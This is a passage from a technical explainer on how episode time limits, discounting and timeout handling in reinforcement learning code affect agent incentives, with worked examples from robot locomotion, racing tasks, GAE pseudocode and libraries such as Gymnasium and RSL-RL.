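The average also shifts as the agent's behaviour changes. To an agent without a clock, a timeout looks like a random event that can occur in any state. The starting state seems to end the episode with probability 1/T if the agent stays there for the whole episode, but seems never to end it if the agent always leaves at once.

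These errors can spread to states from which the agent cannot reach any reward before the deadline. In a small grid world, Pardo and colleagues gave an agent three steps to reach a goal worth 50 or another worth 20. Each move had a penalty of 1, and staying put had none. An agent without a clock treated about a third of its moves as endings and bootstrapped from the rest. With γ = 0.99, the paper's formula gives a cell four moves from the larger goal a value of about 12, although the agent cannot reach that goal in three steps. The agent set off for goals it could not reach in time, while a time-aware agent learned to stay put in those cells.

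### Two problems that depend on the clock

Pardo and colleagues designed the Last Moment problem to isolate this effect. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap, where every further step gives a reward of −1 until the episode ends at step T.

Jumping with k steps left gives a total of 1 − (k − 1), or 2 − k. In a ten-step episode, an agent that jumps immediately gets −8. With two steps left it gets 0, and with one step left it gets 1, because the episode ends before the trap gives any penalty. The best policy is to wait nine steps and then jump. An agent without a clock cannot tell the tenth step from the first, so the best it can do is always stay in A, for a total of 0.

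Their Queue of Cars problem offers a less extreme choice. The agent drives a car stuck in slow traffic, nine slots from its exit, and gets a reward of 1 only if it reaches the exit in time. Staying in the queue has a 50 percent chance of moving the car forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80 percent chance of moving it forward but a 10 percent chance of causing a collision, which ends the episode.

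The right amount of risk depends on the time left. The table gives the chance of reaching the exit from one slot away, assuming the car otherwise stays where it is and the agent chooses well on later steps.

| Steps left | Stay in the queue now | Overtake now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 89% |

With one step left, a collision is no worse than failing to advance, so overtaking is better. With two steps left, the car does better to wait once and overtake only if it has to. The difference is much larger from the start of the queue. If the car has 30 steps to cover nine slots, it succeeds 99 percent of the time by never overtaking and at most 35 percent of the time by always overtaking. If it has only nine steps, it succeeds 0.2 percent of the time by never overtaking and 13 percent of the time by always overtaking.

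Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this problem with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The time-aware agent learned to adjust its risk to the remaining distance and time. Agents that couldn't see the time left could only learn a fixed mix of safe and dangerous actions for each slot, and the mixes they learned were suboptimal and varied with the random seed.

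### The photo finish

Hopper, the one-legged robot mentioned earlier, is an example of how a time limit affects a controller. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort. The episode terminates if the torso drops to 0.7 metres. The observation does not include a clock or the distance covered.

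Pardo and colleagues set a limit of 300 steps, or 2.4 seconds. The time-aware agent hopped forward normally until shortly before the limit and then threw itself forward to gain distance, a move they call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

The dive is sensible under the objective. Suppose the robot normally hops at 2 metres per second, for a reward of 3 per step, and can raise the reward to 4 for 20 steps by diving. At γ = 0.99, the dive gains about 18 in discounted reward. The fall afterward would lose about 245 if the task continued indefinitely, but with the deadline it loses nothing.

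The agent without a clock never learned the dive. Without discounting, its training became very unstable, and it ended up actively standing in place to collect the alive bonus, which reliably earns about 300 over the episode.

Giving PPO agents a clock significantly improved their performance and stability across 19 simulated control tasks. At γ = 0.99, agents without a clock often kept up at first but then stopped improving. Pardo and colleagues attribute the stall to the agents' own progress, because a robot that falls after two seconds never reaches the time limit, while a better one often does. Without discounting, agents without a clock often failed drastically.

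Leaving the time out of the observation does little harm if the agent rarely reaches the limit, if γ is small, or if something else in the observation reveals the time. For example, a robot that runs forward at a steady speed can roughly infer the elapsed time if it observes its position.

Adding a clock is a mistake if the real task doesn't end at T, even if it steadies training. A delivery robot trained that way could learn to dive at the end of each simulated episode. The agent may also learn to replay a timed sequence of movements and ignore its surroundings. SB3-Contrib's *Gym Wrappers* documents a wrapper that adds the remaining time to the observation. To check for this problem, the wrapper has a test mode in which the remaining time is always zero. Poor results in that mode don't prove that the agent is replaying a sequence, because zero also means that time is up, and an agent that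 has learned a legitimate last-second manoeuvre may try it immediately.

### How a deadline changes what a crash is worth

With a per-step penalty, a longer deadline increases the penalty an agent can avoid by crashing early. Suppose an agent early in training never reaches the finish, and it loses 0.1 per step and 5 for crashing. If the task ends after 40 steps, driving until the deadline loses 4, which is better than crashing. If it ends after 1,200 steps, driving loses 120, which is 115 more than crashing immediately. Without discounting, crashing immediately is better whenever the deadline is more than 50 steps away.

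At γ = 0.99, the switch comes at 69 steps, and the break-even formula caps the loss from driving at 10. If the time limit only resets the simulator and the algorithm bootstraps correctly, changing T doesn't affect this comparison, because the beginner expects to lose 10 by driving on whatever the time limit is.

Shortening a real deadline reduces the incentive to crash, but it can make standing still the best choice. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculates when this happens for simulated pedestrians that lose reward in proportion to the energy they use. Walking at the most efficient speed uses energy twice as fast as standing. If the goal is 12 metres away and that speed is 1.5 metres per second, the walk takes 8 seconds and uses as much energy as standing for 16. With a limit of 10 seconds, a pedestrian loses less by not moving. Walking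 is the better choice only if the limit is more than twice the walking time.

The paper also considers penalizing any pedestrian that runs out of time for the energy it would have needed to walk the remaining distance. In the example, standing still for 10 seconds would then carry the same penalty as standing for 26 seconds, while walking would carry the same penalty as standing for 16, so running out of time would no longer avoid the penalty for walking.

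*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) achieves the same thing by carrying the penalties across resets. A robot arm receives −1 per step until it reaches a target. If it runs out of time, the program moves the arm to a new starting position, keeps the same target and subtracts an extra penalty for the reset, so timing out doesn't end the penalties. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an arm that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385.

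A close deadline has a different effect on agents that earn a positive reward per step, because they lose less by crashing. Suppose a car earns 1 per step for progress and loses 0.1 per step as a time penalty, for a net reward of 0.9, and a collision ends the episode without further penalty. The car can gain an extra 3 by cutting a corner so sharply that it then hits a wall. Crashing forfeits 180 with 200 steps left but only 1.8 with two steps left, so cutting the corner raises the total reward only near the deadline.

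An explicit crash penalty above 3 would prevent this, because it doesn't shrink as the deadline approaches. It would not prevent a crash just after the deadline, as with Hopper's dive. To discourage that, the designer has to reward the agent for ending in a state from which it could safely continue.

### Rewarding only the end of the episode

*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, mentioned earlier for its robots that put off walking, uses a deadline deliberately. The researchers gave ANYmal, a four-legged robot, six seconds to reach a target 1 to 5 metres away. The robot observes the target's position and the time left. It receives its task reward only during the last second:

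r = 1 / (1 + distance²)

This gives 1 at the target, 0.8 at half a metre and 0.2 at 2 metres.

If the robot earned this reward throughout the episode, it would do best to reach the target as fast as possible, which encourages violent movements. It would also lose reward whenever it slowed down before a jump or walked around an obstacle. With the reward given only at the end, it can choose its route and gait, and can reduce its penalties for effort and impacts without giving up any task reward.

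The reward window has to be long enough to make the robot stop and stand securely. When the window was too short, the policy learned to jump or lean toward the target at the last moment, much like the Hopper agent. In simulation the episode ends before the robot falls, but a real robot would crash.

Discounting reduces later penalties, so the policy learned to wait and then run at the last moment. Suppose the robot takes 50 steps per second and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Walking steadily for five seconds at a penalty of 0.01 per step gives a total penalty of 2.5, or 0.92 after discounting. Waiting three seconds and then running for two at a penalty of 0.04 per step gives a total of 4, but only 0.56 after discounting. Training therefore favors waiting and then running, even though it is rougher on the motors.

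The remedy was a penalty for moving slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. In this example, a penalty of 0.005 per step is enough to make steady walking better. But penalties can still make falling worthwhile. The reward in the last second totals at most 50, which is worth only about 3.2 when discounted to the start of the episode. A beginner that averages a penalty of 0.05 per step over the six seconds expects a discounted loss of 4.8, so it would do better to fall immediately with no penalty, even if it were certain to reach the target.

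The researchers also stopped bootstrapping at timeouts. Their earlier training code had bootstrapped there to imitate a task without an end, which made sense for a robot told to hold a set speed indefinitely. The new task ends at a known time that both the policy and the critic can observe, so nothing follows the last step. They report that training became more stable, though they also used larger batches and cut the episodes from 20 seconds to six. Predicting such a late reward remained difficult for the critic, and a different random seed could still make a training run fail.

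The next table compares three policies by the hardest terrain that each could cross 95 percent of the time in simulation.

| Terrain | Reward for following a speed command | Position reward at every step | Position reward in the last second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of each stair | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Width of a gap | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Depth of a pit | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

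Comparing the last two columns is more useful, because both policies earn the same reward for position and differ mainly in when they earn it. The researchers did not tune the every-step version further, so it may score higher with more tuning.

A real robot has to keep working after the six-second limit. For continuous walking, the researchers fixed the remaining time that the policy observed and kept the target 3 metres ahead, so the observed time never ran out. The policy walked steadily, although it had never trained that way, and it walked faster when the fixed time was shorter.

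*Parkour in the Wild* (Rudin, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the same basic design, with a weight of −1 for waiting and −2,000 for terminations such as tipping over. The position reward falls to zero at 2 metres from the target and becomes negative beyond that. At 3 metres, it is −5 per step, or −250 over the last second of the episode at 50 steps per second. Without the termination penalty, a robot that was going to miss its target by 3 metres could get a higher total reward by tipping over before the last second began.

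Evidence that the clock itself helps on a physical robot is weaker. In *Spatiotemporal Agility*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a quadruped to catch a ball in a basket on its back after about one second of flight. The policy observes the time until the ball lands and earns its main position reward only near that moment. On the real robot, the ball landed in the basket or touched its rim in 62 to 64 percent of throws, depending on the distance, compared with 25 to 52 percent for a policy that followed speed commands. In simulation, the new policy was better at short and long distances but much worse between 0.5 and 1 metre, where it caught 22 percent of balls, compared with 67 percent for the other policy. The policies also differ in ways other than the clock, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not isolate its effect.

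## Correcting value estimates when a time limit cuts an episode short

When a time limit only resets the simulator, the correct target on the last step is still r + γV(s′). Code that treats the timeout as a termination uses r alone, so the target is wrong by γV(s′), which is nearly all of the value of continuing.

With γ = 0.99, an agent that would receive the same reward at every step forever has the following targets on the step that reaches the time limit.

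| Reward per step | Correct target | Target if the timeout counts as a termination |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 | 1 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 + 0.99 × (−10) = −10 | −0.1 |

With positive rewards, running out of time looks as bad as a crash. With a per-step penalty, it looks like an escape.

### How the error spreads

The agent cannot see this clock, so timeouts appear to strike at random. Suppose a robot hops steadily, so that its state looks much the same at every moment, and every episode lasts until the limit of T steps. One visit in T then ends in a timeout, and the critic settles where its estimate equals the average target:

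V = (1 − 1/T) × (r + γV) + (1/T) × r = r + γ(1 − 1/T) × V

The miscounted timeouts have the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − 1/T). Solving for V gives r/(1 − γ(1 − 1/T)).

| Time limit T | Effective discount factor | Learned value at +1 per step (true value 100) | Learned value at −0.1 per step (true value −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9890 | 91 | −9.1 |
| 300 | 0.9867 | 75 | −7.5 |
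| 100 | 0.9801 | 50 | −5.0 |

The error also adds noise. With T = 1,000 and a reward of +1, a critic whose estimate has settled at 91 gets a target of about 91 on most steps and 1 at each timeout. Its mean squared error stays at about 8, although every reward is the same and a correct critic would have no error.

Because the error pulls estimates toward zero, it can hide a bad reward function. Suppose a car loses 0.1 per step, never reaches the finish and has a crash penalty of 7. Driving on loses 10, so crashing is better. With T = 100 and miscounted timeouts, the critic estimates the loss from driving on as only 5, so the car keeps driving. If the designer then corrects the timeout code, the car may start to crash, and the correction will look like the cause even though the reward function favoured crashing all along.

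With positive rewards, the error can lead an agent to crash even when the reward function doesn't favour crashing. Suppose a car earns 1 per step and can gain 60 at once by taking a shortcut that ends in a wall. Driving on is worth 100, but if the critic estimates that value at 50, the shortcut looks better.

Timeouts can all fall on the same stretch of track if every car starts from the same place on the grid and drives at about the same speed. The critic then has no correct targets there to average with the wrong ones. At −0.1 per step, it learns a value of −0.1 where time runs out and about −1 ten steps earlier, instead of −10, which pushes the policy toward that stretch. At +1 per step, it learns values of 1 and about 10 instead of 100, which pushes the policy away from it.

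### Partial-episode bootstrapping

The correction is to bootstrap at a timeout exactly as on any other step. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. For one-step targets, it needs only one condition:

```
if terminated:
    target = reward
else:                      # includes timeouts
    target = reward + gamma * V(state_reached)
```

Here `state_reached` is the state at the end of the step, before any reset. An algorithm that learns action values uses the highest Q(s′, a) in place of V(s′). If a robot falls on the step that reaches the time limit, `terminated` and `truncated` are both true. The target should be the same as for any other fall, so the condition checks only `terminated`.

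PPO needs a little more, because it usually looks further ahead than one step. It judges an action by its advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic expected. After one step, the estimate of this is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This estimate depends heavily on the critic. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) reduces that dependence by adding the δ values of later steps, each with less weight than the one before:

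A = δ₀ + γλ δ₁ + (γλ)² δ₂ + …

The designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the first step counts, and at λ = 1, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel out, so the actual rewards determine the result. Rudin and colleagues used λ = 0.95 with γ = 0.99, so each later δ has 94 percent of the weight of the one before it.

Programs calculate the sum backward through a batch of steps:

```
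A = 0
for t from the last step of the batch to the first:
    if terminated[t]:
        next_value = 0
    else:
        next_value = V(state_reached[t])

    delta = reward[t] + gamma * next_value - V(state[t])

    if terminated[t] or truncated[t]:
        A = delta                      # a new episode follows
    else:
        A = delta + gamma * lam * A

    advantage[t] = A
    value_target[t] = A + V(state[t])
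```

*The Value of Autoresetting* explains that the next state's value must be set to zero only at a termination, but the running sum must restart at every episode boundary, because the following step in the batch belongs to another episode. Using the same flag for both causes an error, whether the flag marks only terminations or every boundary.

| Next value becomes zero at | Sum restarts at | Result |
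|---|---|---|
| Terminations | Terminations and timeouts | Correct |
| Terminations and timeouts | Terminations and timeouts | Timeouts count as crashes |
| Terminations | Terminations | Advantages from a new episode leak into the old one |

When a timeout is treated as a crash, GAE also carries the error back to earlier actions. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and its critic correctly estimates a value of 100 everywhere, so every δ should be zero. Treating the timeout as a crash gives the last step a δ of 1 − 100 = −99. The advantage is −93 for the action one step earlier, −54 ten steps earlier, and −4.6 fifty steps earlier. At 50 steps per second, the update discourages everything the robot did in its last second, even if it was walking perfectly.

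Partial-episode bootstrapping depends on a reasonable value estimate for the state where the time limit ended the episode. This estimate is easy to learn in Hopper, because the observation doesn't include the distance covered, so a hop at step 200 looks like a hop at step 50. But if a car always starts on the grid and never gets past the third corner before the reset, its critic has no data on what follows, and bootstrapping spreads the unreliable estimate to states earlier on the track. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states widely enough for the agent to explore the whole task.

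### Flags and automatic resets in Gymnasium

The calculation is simple if the program distinguishes timeouts from other episode endings, but many programs that used Gym's old "done" flag did not. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN, or deep Q-network, is a standard algorithm that learns action values) and found that only one handled timeouts correctly. That tutorial came from TensorFlow Agents, whose environments return a discount factor at each step instead of a "done" flag.

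Gym's developers considered less disruptive changes, such as a "done" value that carried extra information. They rejected these because old programs would have kept running without using it. Returning two separate flags changed the number of values a program receives at each step, so its author has to notice the change.

Separate flags help only if the environment sets them correctly. In Gymnasium, the TimeLimit wrapper counts steps and sets "truncated" at the limit. According to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit*, nothing else sets this flag unless the environment defines its own truncation. If a custom environment counts its own steps and returns "terminated" at the limit, even a correct algorithm will treat the time limit as a true ending.

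Errors also persist in established libraries. MatthewCWeston (2026) submitted a fix to RLlib, a widely used training library, for two faults that appeared when λ was zero. The library did not use the critic's estimate for the last observation of a truncated episode, and it left the reward for a real ending out of the targets of earlier states.

Even with the right flags, a program can bootstrap from the wrong state. Most training set-ups run many copies of the simulator at once and reset each copy as soon as its episode ends, so that no copy waits for the others. The reset replaces the last observation of the old episode with the first observation of the new one. Unless the program saves the old observation first, it loses the state whose value it needs.

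Gymnasium offers three ways to handle this, which Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes with example code.

| Reset mode | What the program receives when an episode ends | What the training code has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Next-step (the default) | The last observation; the reset happens at the next call | Leave out the following step, which only performs the reset |
| Same-step | The first observation of the new episode; `info["final_obs"]` holds the last one of the old episode | Use the saved observation as the state reached |
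| Disabled | The last observation | Reset the finished copies itself |

In next-step mode, the step that performs the reset looks like a normal transition from the end of one episode to the start of the next, although the environment ignores the agent's action. A program that trains on this step pulls its value estimate for the last state toward the value of the starting state. After a timeout, the program uses that same estimate for bootstrapping.

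Next-step mode suits simulators with slow resets, because no copy has to wait while another both steps and resets. Same-step mode wastes no steps but requires evaluating the critic an extra time at each timeout. Towers warns that training code has to be written for a particular mode, so a designer who changes simulators should check which mode the new one uses.

### Crashes that count as restarts

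A program can also make the opposite mistake of bootstrapping at a real crash. Suppose a car is in a difficult corner, where driving on is worth 20. Hitting the wall brings a penalty of 5 and ends the episode, and a new episode starting on the grid is worth 50. With γ = 0.99, the target for the crash depends on whether the code bootstraps.

| What the code does at the crash | Target |
|---|---|
| Stops, as it should | −5 |
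| Bootstraps from the state after the reset | −5 + 0.99 × 50 = 44.5 |
| Bootstraps from the crashed state, which the critic values at 20 | −5 + 0.99 × 20 = 14.8 |

Bootstrapping from the state after the reset credits a crash with the value of the whole next episode. As a result, the car gains 24.5 by hitting the wall instead of driving on. The better it drives from the starting grid, the more it gains by crashing whenever it gets into trouble. This error teaches the car to crash early even without a per-step penalty.

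If the rewards are mostly negative, the same fault discourages crashing. With a starting value of −10, a crash would appear to be worth −14.9, and the car would avoid crashing even if the reward function favoured it.

Designers trying to fix timeouts can accidentally record transitions between separate episodes. In Lightrun's *Infinite horizon tasks are handled like episodic tasks*, a copy of a bug report, a user considered never reporting the end of an episode and resetting the simulator by hand. The user realized that this would fill the agent's memory with transitions from the last state of one episode to the first state of the next.

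Bootstrapping from the crashed state removes the loss of future reward that normally discourages a crash. The critic never trains on a step that starts from a crashed state, so its estimate there comes from similar states, such as the car just before impact. If the critic gives these two states the same value, the crash is unavoidable, and the car earns 1 for its speed on the last step with no crash penalty, then a discount factor of 0.99 gives V = 1 + 0.99V, or V = 100. Hitting the wall then appears as good as driving forever at that speed. *AGILE* also bootstraps at falls, but subtracts an offset to make falling worse than continuing.

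A program can handle crashes correctly and still bootstrap from the state after the reset when an episode times out. If a car is stuck in gravel with a value of 5 when time runs out, its target should be about 5. Bootstrapping from the starting state, with a value of 50, raises the target to about 50, so the agent learns to value getting stuck as if it led back to the starting grid.

### The shortcut in PPO and RSL-RL

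Many programs correct timeouts by changing only the reward. At a timeout, they add γV(s′) to the reward and then treat the step as a termination. The PPO code of duo_ai, which follows a fix in the Stable-Baselines3 library, does this by computing V(s′) from the saved last observation. The result is the same as in the pseudocode above, because δ = (r + γV(s′)) + 0 − V(s) and the sum still restarts at the boundary. The program should keep the added value out of its reward records, because it would make episodes that reach the time limit look much more rewarding than they were.

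Rudin and colleagues needed this correction for legged robots because episodes could time out partway through a batch. They trained 4,096 simulated robots at once, with only 24 steps per robot between updates. An episode could last 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, so a full episode spanned about 42 updates. Each batch held 98,304 steps, so about 98 robots would time out per batch if none fell, most of them before the last step. Rudin and colleagues found that other PPO programs often avoided the problem by assuming that an environment never timed out or did so only on the last step of a batch, where the algorithm bootstraps anyway.

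Their code developed into RSL-RL, a training library for robotics. Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues (2025) state in *RSL-RL* that the library's PPO algorithm handles timeouts properly and that the library requires simulators to use same-step resets. It can also end some of the first episodes early at random, so that thousands of robots don't all reach the time limit on the same step.

However, the simulator doesn't normally give the library the last observation. RSL-RL's *Environment* documentation lists only two extra items that the library uses, a record of which robots timed out and a set of values for logging. In Isaac Orbit, the predecessor of NVIDIA's Isaac Lab simulator, the code calculates observations after resetting the robots, so the last state has already gone. The nearest state that the algorithm can still evaluate is the one before the final step, which gives the target

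r + γV(s) in place of r + γV(s′)

The shortcut's error in the target is γ(V(s) − V(s′)). A robot walking steadily changes little in a fiftieth of a second, so V(s) and V(s′) are nearly equal and the error is small. If the robot stumbles on the final step and its value drops from 60 to 20, the target is 39.6 too high with γ = 0.99. The shortcut also gives the last action no credit or blame for the state it led to. But if one step in a thousand is a timeout, even an error of 39.6 at every timeout would raise the average target by only 0.04. Treating timeouts as crashes would cause an error of γV(s′) at each one.

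Designers who use RSL-RL with Isaac Lab should check the `is_finite_horizon` setting. According to Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab_rl.rsl_rl.vecenv_wrapper*, the wrapper between the two passes on timeouts only if this setting is false. If it is true, RSL-RL receives an ordinary "done" flag and treats every timeout as a termination. That is correct for a task with a real deadline and a time-aware agent, but it brings back the original error for a robot that should walk indefinitely.

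The same program copies the "truncated" flag without checking whether the robot also fell on that step, so a fall on the last permitted step can count as a timeout. This should be rare, and a designer can prevent it by reporting a timeout only when "terminated" is false.

### Why soft actor-critic has to keep the last state

PPO can use a rough value estimate at timeouts partly because it discards each batch after learning from it. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them many times. This reuse makes SAC attractive for training on real robots, where data is hard to collect, but it also means SAC can't calculate the value at a timeout once and store the result.

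The program has to store the state itself, rather than an estimate of its value, and evaluate it again at each update. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) give two reasons in *Bridging the Gap*. The critic keeps changing, so a stored estimate becomes outdated. SAC also calculates the value of a state from actions that its current policy would choose there, and the policy changes too.

With their settings, a stored value could be about 5,000 updates old when the program uses it. The buffer holds 5 million steps, and 8,192 simulated robots add 196,608 steps per iteration, so a step remains for about 25 iterations of 200 updates each. Suppose the critic valued the last state at 20 early in training and values it at 80 after the robot has improved. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the stored estimate would give a target of 20.8, while the current one would give 80.2.

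Sabatini and colleagues extended RSL-RL and changed the simulator's code to provide the observation from before the reset. At a timeout, the buffer stores this observation as the next state. It also stores a flag b for a timeout and a flag d for any ending. The target is

r + γ × (b + 1 − d) × V(next state)

where V also includes SAC's bonus for varied actions. The factor in brackets is 1 on an ordinary step (b = 0, d = 0), 0 at a fall (b = 0, d = 1) and 1 at a timeout (b = 1, d = 1). As in Isaac Lab's program, b must not be 1 when the robot has fallen, or the formula will bootstrap through the fall.

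Their critic uses the rewards of five successive steps instead of one, so a timeout can also occur inside that window. If the time limit ends the episode on the second step, the target is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(last state before the reset)

and the remaining three steps, which belong to the next episode, don't count. After a fall on the second step, the target is only r₁ + γr₂.

With this and several other changes, SAC matched PPO's rewards on four-legged robots and exceeded them on humanoids, using the same reward functions, although it took longer to train. Sabatini and colleagues did not test the timeout correction separately, so its share of the improvement is unknown. They used γ = 0.97, which reduces the error's average effect. By the formula above, values are 3 percent too low with a limit of 1,000 steps, compared with 9 percent at γ = 0.99.

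### How much the correction helps

Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper with partial-episode bootstrapping in episodes of only 200 steps, or 1.6 seconds, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or more than two hours. In their main comparison, they trained Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d in episodes of 300 steps and tested them for up to a million. The agents that used partial-episode bootstrapping did significantly better than standard PPO, even when standard PPO trained in episodes of 1,000 steps.

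The correction also helped in a task with no falls or other terminations. In Infinite Cube Pusher, a ball pushes a cube to a target for a reward of 1, and then a new target appears. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, about long enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the corrected agent reached far more targets than the standard one. If an agent's value estimates include no reward after step 50, it has little incentive to leave the cube in a good position for the next target.

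A similar effect appeared in the three-step grid world with goals worth 50 and 20. The corrected agent always headed for the larger goal instead of the nearest one. Miscounting a third of the steps as endings reduces the effective discount factor from 0.99 to 0.66. When the agent is six moves from the larger goal and two from the smaller, the larger then appears to be worth 3.6 and the smaller 11.5. With the correction, they are worth about 42 and 18.

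Replay buffers can make the error worse. Pardo and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which an agent had to cross a difficult grid world, with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. Without the correction, performance deteriorated quickly as the buffer grew. With it, the agent learned much faster and buffer size made almost no difference, averaged over 30 random seeds.

Their explanation is that timeouts happen in different places as the agent improves, so old records no longer reflect the current risk of running out of time. The per-step penalty probably makes this worse. Suppose a move leads to a state 49 steps from the goal, so its true value without discounting is −50. If one in ten stored copies of that move ended in a timeout, the average target is −1 + 0.9 × (−49) = −45.1. The move looks nearly five steps better than it is because the agent ran out of time there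 in the past. A large buffer keeps those records for longer.

The correction also helped with other algorithms and robots. Rudin and colleagues found that it raised ANYmal's total reward by about 10 to 20 percent on both flat and rough terrain and greatly reduced the critic's error, although the robot could learn without it. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) tested the correction with TD3, an algorithm that uses a replay buffer. Over ten training runs per task, it improved results significantly, especially for the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often than the others. HalfCheetah's episodes can end only at the time limit, so without the correction every ending is a false termination.

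In GitHub's *PPO Implementation Ignores Time Limits*, a developer responded to a report of the error by saying that correct handling doesn't usually change performance much. This can be true when agents rarely reach the limit or the limit is long. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 10,000 steps, the average estimate is about 1 percent too low. A short test early in training can also miss the error, because agents seldom survive until the limit at that stage.

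## Rewarding speed in racing without rewarding a crash

A racing agent's reward needs to encourage it to drive fast and stay on the track. A designer can either deduct a time penalty at every step or give a progress reward for each metre the car advances along the track's centre line.

In *Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning*, Fernandes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car for the track of the Portuguese National Robotics Championship. At first, the car lost reward in proportion to its distance from the middle of its lane, and the reward did not depend on speed. Leaving the track brought a penalty of 10 and ended the episode. The car learned to crash as quickly as possible. As with the falling robots, a one-off penalty of 10 may be too small, because a car that cannot yet steer can lose more than that by driving on. The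 researchers then added a reward for speed, and the car learned to follow the track in a simplified simulation.

Their reward depends on the speed the policy commands, so a car could also earn it by driving the wrong way. To prevent this, the researchers numbered the sections of the track and ended the episode with a penalty of 10 when the car entered the wrong one. A progress reward penalizes driving backward without such a rule.

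### One lap under both rewards

The earlier one-minute lap had a time penalty of 0.1 per step, a finish bonus of 200 and a crash penalty of 5. An alternative is a progress reward of 1 per metre on a 240-metre lap, with the same crash penalty and no finish bonus. At a steady speed, a car that needs 1,200 steps earns 0.2 per step, and one that needs 1,000 steps earns 0.24. The table compares the returns from the starting grid under the two schemes.

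| What the car does | Time penalty, γ = 1 | Time penalty, γ = 0.99 | Progress, γ = 1 | Progress, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes in 50 seconds | 100 | −9.991 | 240 | 24 |
| Finishes in 60 seconds | 80 | −9.999 | 240 | 20 |
| Crashes at once | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Stands still forever | No lower limit | −10 | 0 | 0 |

With the time penalty, the car still gains 5 at γ = 0.99 by crashing instead of finishing in a minute. With the progress reward, it loses 25 by crashing, which is the crash penalty plus the 20 it would have earned by driving on. A car halfway round the lap also loses about 25 by crashing.

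The time penalty also gives the car almost no incentive to drive faster at γ = 0.99, because saving ten seconds raises the return by only 0.008. With the progress reward, the same saving raises the return from 20 to 24, because a faster car earns more reward from the first step onward.

Without discounting, the progress reward does not encourage speed, because the rewards add up to the distance covered and a slow lap earns the same 240 as a fast one. A designer can fix this by discounting, or by letting the car continue into the next lap until a fixed time limit, so that a faster car covers more distance.

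### Why discounting makes cars brake too little

A driver who brakes for a corner gives up some progress now for more progress later. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that discounting weakens the incentive to brake. For one of their cars, they used γ = 0.98 with ten steps a second. Suppose that braking loses 10 metres now and gains 14 metres on the next straight, five seconds later. The discounted gain is 14 × 0.98^50 = 5.1, so the car gets a higher return by not braking, although it ends up 4 metres behind where braking would have put it. In this example, braking gives the higher return only when γ is above about 0.993.

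The same γ can discount future rewards at very different rates per second in different systems, because it applies per step and step lengths vary. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent trained to drive from camera images. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a small real car trained to race, which beat an expert human driver. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained racing drone, and *Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) describes a one-tenth-scale car trained to drift through corners.

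| System | γ | Steps per second | Time for a reward to lose half its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs and colleagues | 0.98 | 10 | 3.4 s |
| Vasco and colleagues | 0.9896 | 10 | 6.6 s |
| Czechmanowski and colleagues | 0.99 | 20 | 3.4 s |
| Verraest and colleagues | 0.997 | 90 | 2.6 s |
| Ilie and colleagues | 0.99 (library default) | 100 | 0.7 s |

Discounting also reduces the future reward that a car loses by crashing. If the car drives at a steady speed and earns a reward of 1 per metre, the discounted reward for driving on equals the number of metres it covers in 1/(1 − γ) steps. For Czechmanowski and colleagues' car, that is five seconds of driving, or a reward of 15 at 3 metres per second. Their explicit penalty for leaving the track is only 1, so if the algorithm treats leaving the track as a termination, most of the deterrent comes from the lost progress reward. At the same speed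 and γ but with 100 steps a second, the discounted reward for driving on would be only 3.

### CarRacing

CarRacing, a top-down driving game in Gymnasium, combines a time penalty with a form of progress reward. According to the Farama Foundation's *Car Racing* page, the car loses 0.1 every frame and gains 1000/N when it first touches each of the track's N tiles. A car that visits every tile in 732 frames scores 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8. The episode terminates when the car has visited every tile. It also terminates if the car leaves the playing field, and the reward for that step is −100. A time limit truncates the episode after 1,000 steps.

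The next table compares this car with one that never moves and one that heads straight off the field. It assumes the finisher collects tiles at a steady rate and the car heading off the field leaves it on frame 100 without touching a new tile. The discounted rows also assume the algorithm bootstraps at the time limit, so standing still counts as losing 0.1 per frame forever.

| | Finishes in 732 frames | Stands still | Drives off the field |
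|---|---|---|---|
| Score for one episode, no discounting | 926.8 | −100 | −109.9 |
| γ = 0.99 | 126.5 | −10 | −43.3 |
| γ = 0.999 | 657 | −100 | −100 |
| γ = 0.9995 | 776 | −200 | −104.8 |

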